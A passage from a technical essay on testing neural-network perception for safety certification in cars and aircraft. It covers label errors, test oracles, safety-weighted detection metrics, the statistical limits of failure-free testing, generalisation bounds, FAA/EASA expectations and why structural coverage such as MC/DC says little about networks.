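| Runway seen from a taxiing aircraft | 1,739 of 13,504 (13%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17%) |
| Road seen from a simulated car | 1,567 of 26,028 (6%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6%) |

Some of the extra faults among rare inputs may come from poor images. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for images from the common region, and they expect images from too far outside that region to stop resembling the training data.

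All these coverage figures are relative to the autoencoder's training data. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the latent variables are usable only for inputs from the same distribution. If the data contain no snow, no latent variable represents snow, and a test set without snow can reach 100% coverage. Handwritten attribute lists can have gaps too, but a reviewer can read one and notice that snow is missing.

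*RBT4DNN* (2025) generates images that meet a written requirement's precondition and checks the network's output against the matching postcondition. It is the closest of these methods to requirements-based testing, but when it finds no faults, it cannot yet show how much of the precondition the images covered.

Testing with thousands of generated images also requires a way to judge thousands of outputs. *CIT4DNN* counts an image as a "fault" when two networks trained on the same data disagree on it, for instance by steering in clearly different directions. At least one network must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which, and it misses every error that both networks make.

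## Deciding whether a perception output is correct

The expected result of test T1 for the landing warning is "on" because HLR-1 requires it. The requirement to report every pedestrian isn't enough to determine the expected output for a photograph, because someone first has to find the pedestrians in it. Dola and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a disagreement between two networks as a fault. To determine which network was right, testers need a test oracle, and for perception they have to build one.

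### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects what a system did in a test. It measures oracles against the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An oracle that rejects a program only when it crashes is complete but not sound, because a program can run without crashing and still print the wrong number.

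Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by the source of the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. The oracle comes from a formal specification in 317 of them and from another source, such as an older version of the program, in 245. In another 76, the oracle detects only obvious failures. The remaining 56 cover cases with no automatic oracle, where a person has to judge the outputs.

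Almost anyone can point to the pedestrians in a clear photograph, but nobody can write down the rule they used. This differs from the problem of testing a program written to find an answer that nobody knew. A network that copies a lookup table has neither problem, because the table gives the right output. Since perception has no written rule, its usual oracle is a human judge, whom Barr and colleagues describe as the final source of oracle information. This oracle is often not independent of the network, because developers commonly train and test on labels from the same annotators, working to the same instructions.

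### How people make the labels

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 street photographs from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Their procedure is more careful than most, and it shows where labelling involves judgement.

1. *Instructions.* Someone decides what counts. One rule, which *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) discusses, is that a person with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian and not a rider. Under this rule, a cyclist who puts a foot down at a red light becomes a pedestrian.
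2. *Annotation.* Three annotators draw boxes around every person who does not have one yet. In a separate task, annotators mark people with points and then draw boxes around the points. The researchers merge the results and remove duplicates.
3. *Disagreement.* Eleven people answer whether each box contains a real human, and eleven answer what the person is doing. If 9 of 11 see a human and 8 of 11 choose "walking, running or standing", the box gets a score of 9/11 × 8/11 ≈ 0.60. Such a score is called a soft label.
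4. *Adjudication.* Where the answers are split, eleven more people answer each question. The researchers then choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the object in this example is a pedestrian, and with 0.8 it isn't.

Each box took about 48 answers and 125 seconds of work on average. Asking eleven people only "Is it a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval for the resulting score was 0.41 wide on average. Penquitt and colleagues found that relabelling with low-quality methods like this introduced more errors than it removed.

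### How often the labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. Correcting the labels did not change which models ranked highest, but a safety argument depends on a model's error rate rather than its ranking.

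Labels for driving data can also be missing or badly placed. Penquitt and colleagues checked 1,497 KITTI photographs in which the original annotators had labelled 896 pedestrians. By a strict count, they found another 206 whose labels were missing or badly placed, or 18% of the combined total. The figure rose to 862, or 49%, when they included ambiguous and very small figures and people in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". Programs that search for label errors missed up to 66% of these errors, mainly because the programs rely on object detectors, which overlook some of the same people as the annotators.

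The group then extended the work to other kinds of object in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), for which experts searched samples of the images for unlabelled objects. In KITTI, the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the corrected labels still missed 11.6%. In Cityscapes, another collection of street images, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%. Many of these objects were tiny, but even among KITTI objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators clearly agreed on, missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels and misplaced labels to 5.5%.

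The same study suggests that networks learn these omissions. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's labels, had an average precision of 74.7 against the original labels and 26.7 against the corrected ones. Average precision falls with both missed objects and false alarms. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the corrected labels. The original test had given YOLOv8-L a higher score for omitting objects that the annotators had missed.

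Labels made from lidar, which measures distance with a laser, can be wrong because objects move during a scan. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres in that time. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found labelled boxes up to 2.5 metres from where the vehicle had been at the label's timestamp. They examined only ten sequences from each of three data sets, and for one set they chose the fastest traffic. When they added random errors of about the measured size to the test labels, the same detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0.

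Audits also miss labeling errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes an internal audit that overlooked an unlabeled motorcycle close to the test car.

### Measuring a 0.1% error rate with 1% wrong labels

Suppose a network classifies each of 100,000 images by whether it contains a pedestrian. The network is wrong on 0.1% of them, the labels are wrong on 1%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated.

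| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 98,901 | 999 |
| Network wrong | 99 | 1 |

The test only compares the network with the labels, so it counts 999 + 99 = 1,098 errors, about 1.1%, or eleven times the true rate. A perfect network would have a measured error rate of 1.0%, so the test barely distinguishes it from this one.

If the errors may be related, the test shows even less. Let *d* be the measured rate of disagreement and ℓ the label error rate. The network's true error rate *e* can then lie anywhere in the range

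|d − ℓ| ≤ e ≤ d + ℓ,

which here runs from about 0.1% to 2.1%. At the upper end, the network repeats every wrong label and is also wrong in every disagreement.

Having people re-examine the 1,098 disagreements would reveal 99 network errors and 999 wrong labels, and the corrected estimate would be almost exact. However, this review would miss any image where the network and the label make the same mistake. Suppose a separate check of 1,000 random labels finds ten wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the label error rate is then about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the test set might contain 1,800 wrong labels. In that case, the network would share about 800 of those mistakes, eight times the 100 errors it was assumed to make.

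Testers can reduce this uncertainty by checking images on which the network and the labels agree. If they check about 3,000 and find no mistake, they can be 95% confident that shared errors affect no more than about 0.1% of such images. This works only if the checkers' own error rate is well below 0.1%. The Cityscapes labels still missed 3.8% of objects after several rounds of work by many people, although spotting every distant car is harder than answering one yes/no question.

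### Comparing two outputs of the same network

Labelling is also slow. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a labelling time of 5 to 90 minutes per frame, depending on the level of detail. Metamorphic testing avoids labels by checking a known relation between two outputs. Barr and colleagues illustrate it with a program that calculates eˣ. For any number *a*, eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ must equal 1, so a tester can check the program without knowing the correct value of either.

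For a detector *F* and an operation *m* that mirrors an image from left to right, the relation is

F(m(I)) = m(F(I)).

The boxes in the mirrored image must be mirror images of the original boxes. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only one of the two images, it has made at least one mistake, though the test doesn't show which output is wrong. If it misses the pedestrian in both, it still passes the test. The relation also fails for some objects, since a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right".

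*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports an experiment in which a detector misclassified a car in a generated scene. When only the car's colour changed, the detector gave the correct class with high confidence. A tester could have caught this error without a label by requiring the class to stay the same whatever the colour.

Inserting an object into a recorded scene gives a stronger check. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) does this for systems that combine lidar data from several vehicles. The system must detect the new object, whose position the tester knows, and its correct detections of everything else must stay the same. This can reveal that the system misses an object every time, which the mirror test cannot do. But bounding boxes shift slightly between runs, so requiring an exact match produces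 many false alarms. Testers have to allow some tolerance, and real errors can also pass if the tolerance is too wide.

### Simulated ground truth

A simulator can record the position of every object it draws. *LARD* (2023), a collection of runway images generated with Google Earth, gets its labels automatically this way. These labels can still be wrong, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports spatial offsets in the image sources and mistakes that arise when the generator applies roll, pitch and yaw one after another, because each rotation changes the next. An offset, unlike an annotator's slip, can shift a whole group of labels in the same direction, so a larger test set won't average it out.

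The harder problem is whether the images resemble what a real camera would record. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator can mislead testers by hiding failures when it is easier than reality, or by producing failures that never happen on the road when it has unrealistic flaws. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one family of measurements, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour, and even this did not establish which differences change a test's verdict. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, which depends on details such as reflections and materials.

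### Comparing sensors and networks

Testers can use a second sensor to check perception outputs on real images. If sunlight blinds the camera, radar can still measure the distance to an object ahead, which reveals that the camera missed it. But a radar echo doesn't show whether the object is a person, and different sensors detect different parts of a scene. *AutoVDC* (2025) found KITTI labels for objects that were almost completely hidden from the camera, so a camera network tested against those labels would be marked wrong for missing objects it could barely see. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) shows a saloon car whose label was 0.35 metres too short because part of the car was hidden from the lidar.

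Some faults also affect the comparison. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a calibration fault can shift measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy.

Comparing separately built networks is cheaper, but the networks may fail on the same inputs, as has happened with ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without talking to each other. Most versions failed on some inputs, and these failures coincided significantly more often than they would by chance.

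A model by Littlewood and Miller, which *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies to networks, explains why. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a version built by method A fails on input *x*, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. Over all inputs,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where E is the average and the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Suppose 2% of images are hard, and each network has an even chance of failing on a hard image and never fails on the rest. Each network then fails on 1% of images. If the failures were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.01% of images, but here they coincide on 0.5%.

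Gottschalk and colleagues measured this on small image-classification tasks. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting weights had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60. For two networks that are each wrong 1% of the time, the probability that one is wrong when the other is wrong would be

0.01 + 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.60.

In a yes/no task, a comparison would therefore miss about 60% of each network's errors. With more classes, two networks that are both wrong might give different answers. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation between errors down to zero, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still far from independent.

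*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives an example in which two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. A tester who reviews the disagreements will look at the bicycle but has no reason to look for the dog.

### Images without a right answer

When a bus hides half of a person, a single image may not show enough to tell that the person is there, although the next second of video may resolve the doubt. Even when the image does show enough, the correct box is a matter of convention. Under Peng and colleagues' annotation rules, the box covers the full estimated body. If a detector draws a tight box around only the visible 45% of that area, the overlap is below the common threshold of 50%. The test then records both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person.

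A reflection in a shop window shows a real person, but in the wrong place. Peng and colleagues tell annotators to ignore it, which settles the label but not how the car should respond, since the reflected person may be about to step out from behind a bus.

Some test sets leave doubtful cases unscored. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, does not penalize a tracker for either finding or missing targets in certain ambiguous categories. This is fair for comparing trackers, but in a safety test it could exclude the half-hidden pedestrians whom a car is most likely to hit.

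Soft labels keep these cases in the test. Penquitt and colleagues compared the probabilities from six detectors with the distribution of annotators' answers on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Even for objects that the detectors had located correctly, the two differed by about 25 percentage points or more on average. Average precision did not reveal this gap, because it was almost uncorrelated with the gap's size.

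A network can match its annotators without being safe. If six people in ten see a pedestrian, a network that reports 60% confidence matches them exactly, but the car still has to act on that output. Engineers can write a requirement for how it acts, as Bennaceur and colleagues did when they made their simulated car brake gently at 30% confidence.

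## From accuracy scores to safety requirements

Even with perfect labels, testing a detector shows only which outputs were right and which were wrong. Developers summarize these results in a few scores, and the usual scores leave out most of what determines whether an error can hurt someone.

### Precision, recall and overlap

A scoring program first has to match the detector's boxes with the true ones. It uses the intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For a detected box *D* and a true box *G*,

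IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|.

A detection counts as correct if this value reaches a threshold. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives common thresholds of 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. Two scores follow from the counts:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all true objects

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector reports 1,100, of which 990 are correct. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 99%. If developers lower the confidence required to report a box, recall usually rises and precision falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall.

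These scores differ from a safety requirement such as this invented one: the car shall never leave a pedestrian who is in its path and less than 40 metres away undetected for half a second or longer. Recall is 99% whether the ten missed pedestrians are all on a distant pavement or all directly in front of the car.

IoU also doesn't show whether an error makes an object look nearer or farther away. Say a truck occupies the road from 20 to 30 metres ahead. One detector places it at 18 to 28 metres and another at 22 to 32. If the widths are right, both boxes have an IoU of 8/12, or 0.67. But the first error makes the car brake slightly early, while the second makes the gap look two metres longer than it is.

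### Five misses in a row

The requirement also sets a time limit of half a second, which is five frames at ten frames a second. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a system that tracks objects over time generally doesn't need to detect them in every image, so a single missed frame may do no harm. The important figure is the probability of missing the same person in five consecutive frames, and a per-frame recall of 99% barely constrains it.

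| Relation between misses | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| After each miss, a 90% chance of missing the next frame | 0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.007 |
| Fully correlated | 0.01 |

If misses are independent from frame to frame, the detector occasionally loses each pedestrian for a tenth of a second, but if they are fully correlated, it misses one pedestrian in a hundred entirely. Real misses are likely to be closer to the second case, because the coat, the lighting or the bus that hid the person in one frame is still there in the next. Testers can measure this only by labelling video and recording how long each gap lasts, because unrelated photographs don't show whether a miss continues into the next frame.

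### Weighting errors by their consequences

Researchers have tried to build the missing information into the score. Philion, Kar and Fidler took an early and influential approach in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), which was to measure how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. They trained a network to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. They then ran this planner twice, with the true objects and with the detected ones, and compared the predicted positions *x*:

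PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) ),

where the sum runs over future moments. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Missing a parked car far behind barely changes the score, while missing a fast car nearby changes it a lot.

To test the metric, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which it disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. They asked online workers which set of errors was more dangerous, and 79% of 730 answers agreed with the new metric. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. The metric also measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. In the moment it rated worst for one leading detector, the planner stopped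 for an object that didn't exist.

The score depends on the planner as well. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, so a carmaker that updates its planner has to score its detector again.

Other researchers weight the objects directly. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues proposed relevance metrics for pedestrian detection in 2021, starting with the pedestrian's distance. In its simplest form, such a metric gives each pedestrian *i* a weight *wᵢ* and calculates

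weighted recall = Σ wᵢ (over detected pedestrians) / Σ wᵢ (over all pedestrians).

If 99 distant pedestrians have a weight of 0.01 each and one nearby pedestrian has a weight of 1, a detector that misses only the nearby one has an ordinary recall of 99% and a weighted recall of about 50%.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, base their weights on two factors. Criticality is how urgently the car needs to know about the object. For vehicles, it depends partly on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

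C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5))),

which is about 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. A pedestrian within about five or six metres always gets the maximum. Severity is the harm a collision would do, estimated from accident statistics. The weight is the product of the two, and the most dangerous miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so many good detections can't outweigh it.

Across 4,995 simulated frames leading up to accidents, average recall was 0.95, but the average safety score for objects was only 0.70 out of 1. In one scene, the system never detected the car about to hit it from the left. As that car approached, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The detections came from a statistical model of a sensor, not a neural network, and the factor of 16 is a matter of judgement. The experiment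 shows that the score falls when the system misses dangerous objects, as it was designed to, but not that cars using higher-scoring detectors crash less.

### Checking the metrics against collisions

Two groups have tested whether such scores predict collisions in simulated driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) drove the same simulated car on 36 routes with each of 16 detectors. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier work on NDS-USC, a metric that combines NDS with a check that the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The table shows how strongly the scores correlate with collisions, where 1 is perfect.

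| Metric | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision, weighted towards nearby objects | 0.955 | – |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |

The planner-centric measure did worse than plain average precision, although Schreier and colleagues tested a simpler version than PKL and used only one planner. Weighting by distance helped to predict collisions, but it also favoured cautious cars that completed less of their routes. Average precision predicted collisions well in one study and only moderately in the other, so a developer can't assume that a metric validated on one system will work on another. A correlation also only helps a developer choose between detectors, not estimate how often the chosen one will cause a crash.

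The choice of metric can still matter a great deal. Liao and colleagues scored lidar detectors at a road junction with and without roadside sensors. The roadside sensors raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5. When the researchers gave more weight to the near side of each object, the advantage almost vanished, with scores of 55.1 without the sensors and 55.8 with them. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away.

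They also used this weighting in training. Each part of the true box gets the weight (distance to the centre / distance to that part)^α. For the truck at 20 to 30 metres, with α = 4, the near edge counts 2.4 times as much as the centre and the far edge about half as much. A driving network trained this way planned paths that would have caused a collision in 0.078% of cases, down from 0.111%, averaged over ten training runs. Its NDS fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who selected networks by this standard score would have picked the one with more collisions.

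### From a formal requirement to a probability

All these metrics still give a score, and a safety requirement needs a probability that the car does the right thing. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate one for a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. Their method has four steps:

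1. Count how often the detector reports "pedestrian", "other object" or "nothing" for each true case. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
2. Work out what the car's controller would do after each possible report.
3. Combine the two into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.
4. Use a model checker, a program that explores all possible paths, to calculate the probability that the car meets the requirement.

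This replaces a vague preference for high recall with a measurable trade-off. Higher recall made the simulated car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but the lower precision that came with it made the car more likely to stop for a bin.

A follow-up, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), adapted the confusion matrix to the car's decisions. It used a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance and counted whether the detector noticed any pedestrian, since the car stops for a group as it would for one person. Within ten metres, a detector trained on other data found only 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%), but it noticed a pedestrian in 22 of the 81 images (27%) where pedestrians were the only labelled objects. With this detector, the car met its requirement only about 20% of the time, even at the lowest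 speed. In a separate calculation with invented matrices, the probability of meeting the requirement approached 1 once the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

That last result needs caution because the Markov chain treats each frame as an independent draw from the matrix. For a detector with 99% recall, it would give five straight misses a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the most optimistic value in the table above. Badithela and colleagues leave tracking errors over several frames to future work. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the same kind of matrix to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The aircraft's network recognised the "zero" heading category in 4,748 of 7,035 images, so the model uses a probability of 0.675. Those counts come from test images, so the model's accuracy depends on how closely the images match real taxiways.

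### How much a test without failures can show

Suppose a network makes no errors in *n* independent trials. Its true error rate *p* may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than 10⁻⁹ times an hour, a developer would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. The fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's example would take 10,000 years to accumulate those hours.

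Image tests fall far short of this. A perfect result on 100,000 images gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per image. A camera running at ten frames a second takes 36,000 images an hour, so the error rate could still be as high as about one an hour. Consecutive video frames provide even weaker evidence. If 100,000 frames contain only 1,000 distinct situations, the bound rises to 0.3%.

A developer could answer that one wrong frame is harmless and only five in a row are dangerous. If misses were independent, a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous gaps an hour would require

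36,000 × p⁵ = 10⁻⁹,

which gives a *p* of about 0.2%. About 1,500 error-free images would be enough to show that. If misses were fully correlated, it would take about 10¹⁴. The whole claim therefore rests on an assumption about correlation that nobody can verify with 1,500 images. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection in 1993 to redundant programs: experiments can't establish that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates.

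Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *s* hours is

t / (t + s).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. An assessor who wants more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system was built.

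DO-178C avoids the problem by not assigning failure rates to software, so engineers can't use a design assurance level as a probability in a safety calculation. The standard relies on Rushby's first factor, P(imperfect), being small. A detector with a measured recall of 99% is known to be imperfect, so that factor is 1. The safety case then depends on how often the network fails, which aviation has avoided estimating for software.

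Less critical functions require far fewer failure-free hours. A target of 10⁻⁵ an hour, for a major failure condition, requires 300,000, which Rushby's fleet would accumulate in one year. A target of 10⁻³ requires 3,000. Even this evidence isn't easy to collect before the first aircraft is approved, but the lower requirement is a good reason to begin with low-criticality functions.

### Generalisation bounds

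EASA also wants evidence that a network will perform as well on new inputs as it did in development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Under such a bound, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than a stated gap, with probability 1 − δ.

For a finished network and *n* independent test images that played no part in its development, a standard result gives

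gap = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 100,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.4 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee unless this reuse is carefully controlled. If developers pick the best of 1,000 networks fixed in advance, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ) and the gap grows to 0.7 points. If they look at the failures and then retrain, this formula no longer applies.

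Theorists would prefer a bound that works from the training data, because it would explain why the network generalises. The simplest one has to allow for every network that training could have returned. If there are *N* of them,

gap = √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has N = 2^32,000,000. With 100,000 training images, the gap is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. More refined bounds count only the networks that training is likely to reach, or use the fact that many networks can be compressed, but they are useful only if they remove nearly all of this excess.

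The formula is more useful for small networks whose examples are easy to label. With 1,000 8-bit weights and 10 million examples, the gap is 1.7 points. A network that imitates an existing algorithm can have that many examples because the algorithm labels them.

Both kinds of bound limit an average. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss all of them and add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. The bounds also assume that the aircraft or car will meet the same mix of situations as the data set contains. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, treats evidence of generalisation and robustness as necessary but leaves open how much is enough at each level of criticality.

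### What the FAA asks applicants to quantify

The FAA has focused more on what the finished network does than on how developers train it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the agency has described to industry. The agency expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics and to show that the deployed network meets those requirements. The right-hand column applies the six characteristics to a pedestrian detector.

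| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | Difficulty for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | The expected outputs are labels, which may be wrong |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Engineers can't always tell from an image which side it is on |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Tests can't establish very low rates |
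| Level of confidence | Quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Frames from one video are not independent |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | No agreed measure of a "slight" change to an image |
| Data completeness | Data cover all valid inputs | No complete list of valid images exists |

"Precision" here means closeness to the expected output, not the share of detections that are correct. "Intended" also has an unusual meaning. If the network misses a child in clear daylight, that still counts as intended behaviour because the image lies inside the domain, and the miss shows up only as an error.

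The list suits the system for which the FAA and Collins Aerospace first agreed on a method of compliance. That Level D system recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm. For a perception system, the list lacks how long an error lasts and what the vehicle does as a result, the two quantities that separated a harmless miss from a dangerous one in the pedestrian example. Applicants would have to add these to their own requirements, for instance as a maximum gap in detection at each distance and speed.

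## Why structural coverage says little about a neural network

Any test result depends on which inputs the testers chose. Under DO-178C, testers of ordinary software check that choice by measuring how much of the code their requirements-based tests exercised. This works because programmers write a program's decisions into its code. A neural network's decisions are in its weights, so code coverage doesn't measure them.

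### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage, and the stricter ones apply only at the higher assurance levels.

| Measure | What the tests have to do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Also make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change its decision's outcome on its own | A |

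A decision is a true-or-false expression such as `low && (gear_up || flaps_up)`. Its conditions are the parts that contain no "and", "or" or "not", such as `flaps_up`.

Let A stand for "the aircraft is low", B for "the gear is up" and C for "the flaps are up". The landing-configuration warning is then A and (B or C), and the four tests that its requirements led to look like this:

| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
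|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | true | true | false | on |
| T2 | true | false | true | on |
| T3 | true | false | false | off |
| T4 | false | true | false | off |

To show that a condition matters on its own, testers need two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes:

- A: T1 and T4
- B: T1 and T3
- C: T2 and T3

These four tests therefore achieve full MC/DC, while testing every combination would take eight. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests and exhaustive testing needs 1,024.

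The weaker measures miss more mistakes. T1 alone executes both statements in the function. T1 and T4 together achieve decision coverage, because the height comparison and the final decision each come out both true and false. If the programmer had mistakenly typed `!flaps_up` ("the flaps are not up"), T1 and T4 would still pass. But MC/DC would require a pair of tests that differ only in the flaps, and the only pair that works is T2 and T3, which would both fail.

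Coverage serves two purposes. It finds code that no requirements-based test exercised, which may do something nobody asked for. It also exposes weak tests and missing requirements. The extra line that silenced the horn in parked aircraft illustrates both purposes.

### One input covers the inference code

The program that runs a trained network repeats something like this for each layer:

```c
for (int j = 0; j < n_out; j++) {
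    float z = b[j];
    for (int i = 0; i < n_in; i++)
        z += w[j][i] * x[i];
    if (z > 0) y[j] = z;
    else       y[j] = 0;
}
```

The two loops end when they reach the size of the layer, so their decisions evaluate to both true and false on every run, whatever the image shows. Only the ReLU decision, `if (z > 0)`, depends on the data. The program executes it once for every neuron, so a single run takes both branches if the input makes one neuron active and leaves another inactive. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage, and one such input is enough for all three measures. Many programs calculate the ReLU with a "maximum" instruction, which leaves no branch.

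In the small warning network built by hand earlier, T1 makes the first unit output 1 and the second output 0, so T1 alone gives full MC/DC of the loop. The written version of the same function needed four tests. Changing the first unit's weight on the flaps from 1 to 0 stops the network from warning the crew when only the flaps are up, but T1 still passes and coverage is still 100%.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) reports the same result for real networks. For most of the systems tested, one random input executed all of the code. Ten random inputs gave 100% line coverage for all 15 networks, which included image classifiers, steering networks for cars and malware detectors.

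Line coverage doesn't show which neurons respond to an input, because the program executes the same lines whichever neurons are active. It calculates every neuron's weighted sum each time, but a ReLU neuron with a negative sum outputs zero. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found about 84 active neurons per image. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared about 46. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a more common explanation, that all neurons "are exercised to some degree on every input", but these figures show that many neurons are inactive for any given image.

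Code coverage doesn't distinguish between a neural network's activation patterns, which are the combinations of active and inactive neurons. A network of 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, of these patterns. Within each pattern, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so a pattern roughly corresponds to a path in ordinary code. Some patterns can't occur. In the warning network, the second neuron is never active unless the first one is, so only three of the four patterns are possible.

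Measuring coverage of the inference program is still worthwhile because it can reveal leftover code, but it gives no information about what the network has learned.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neurons instead. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes their measure, neuron coverage, as the counterpart of statement coverage. For a set of tests and a threshold *t*,

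neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons).

This is harder to satisfy than line coverage. Pei and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and set *t* at 0.75. The ten random inputs then covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in the digit classifiers and at most 1.5% of those in three large image classifiers.

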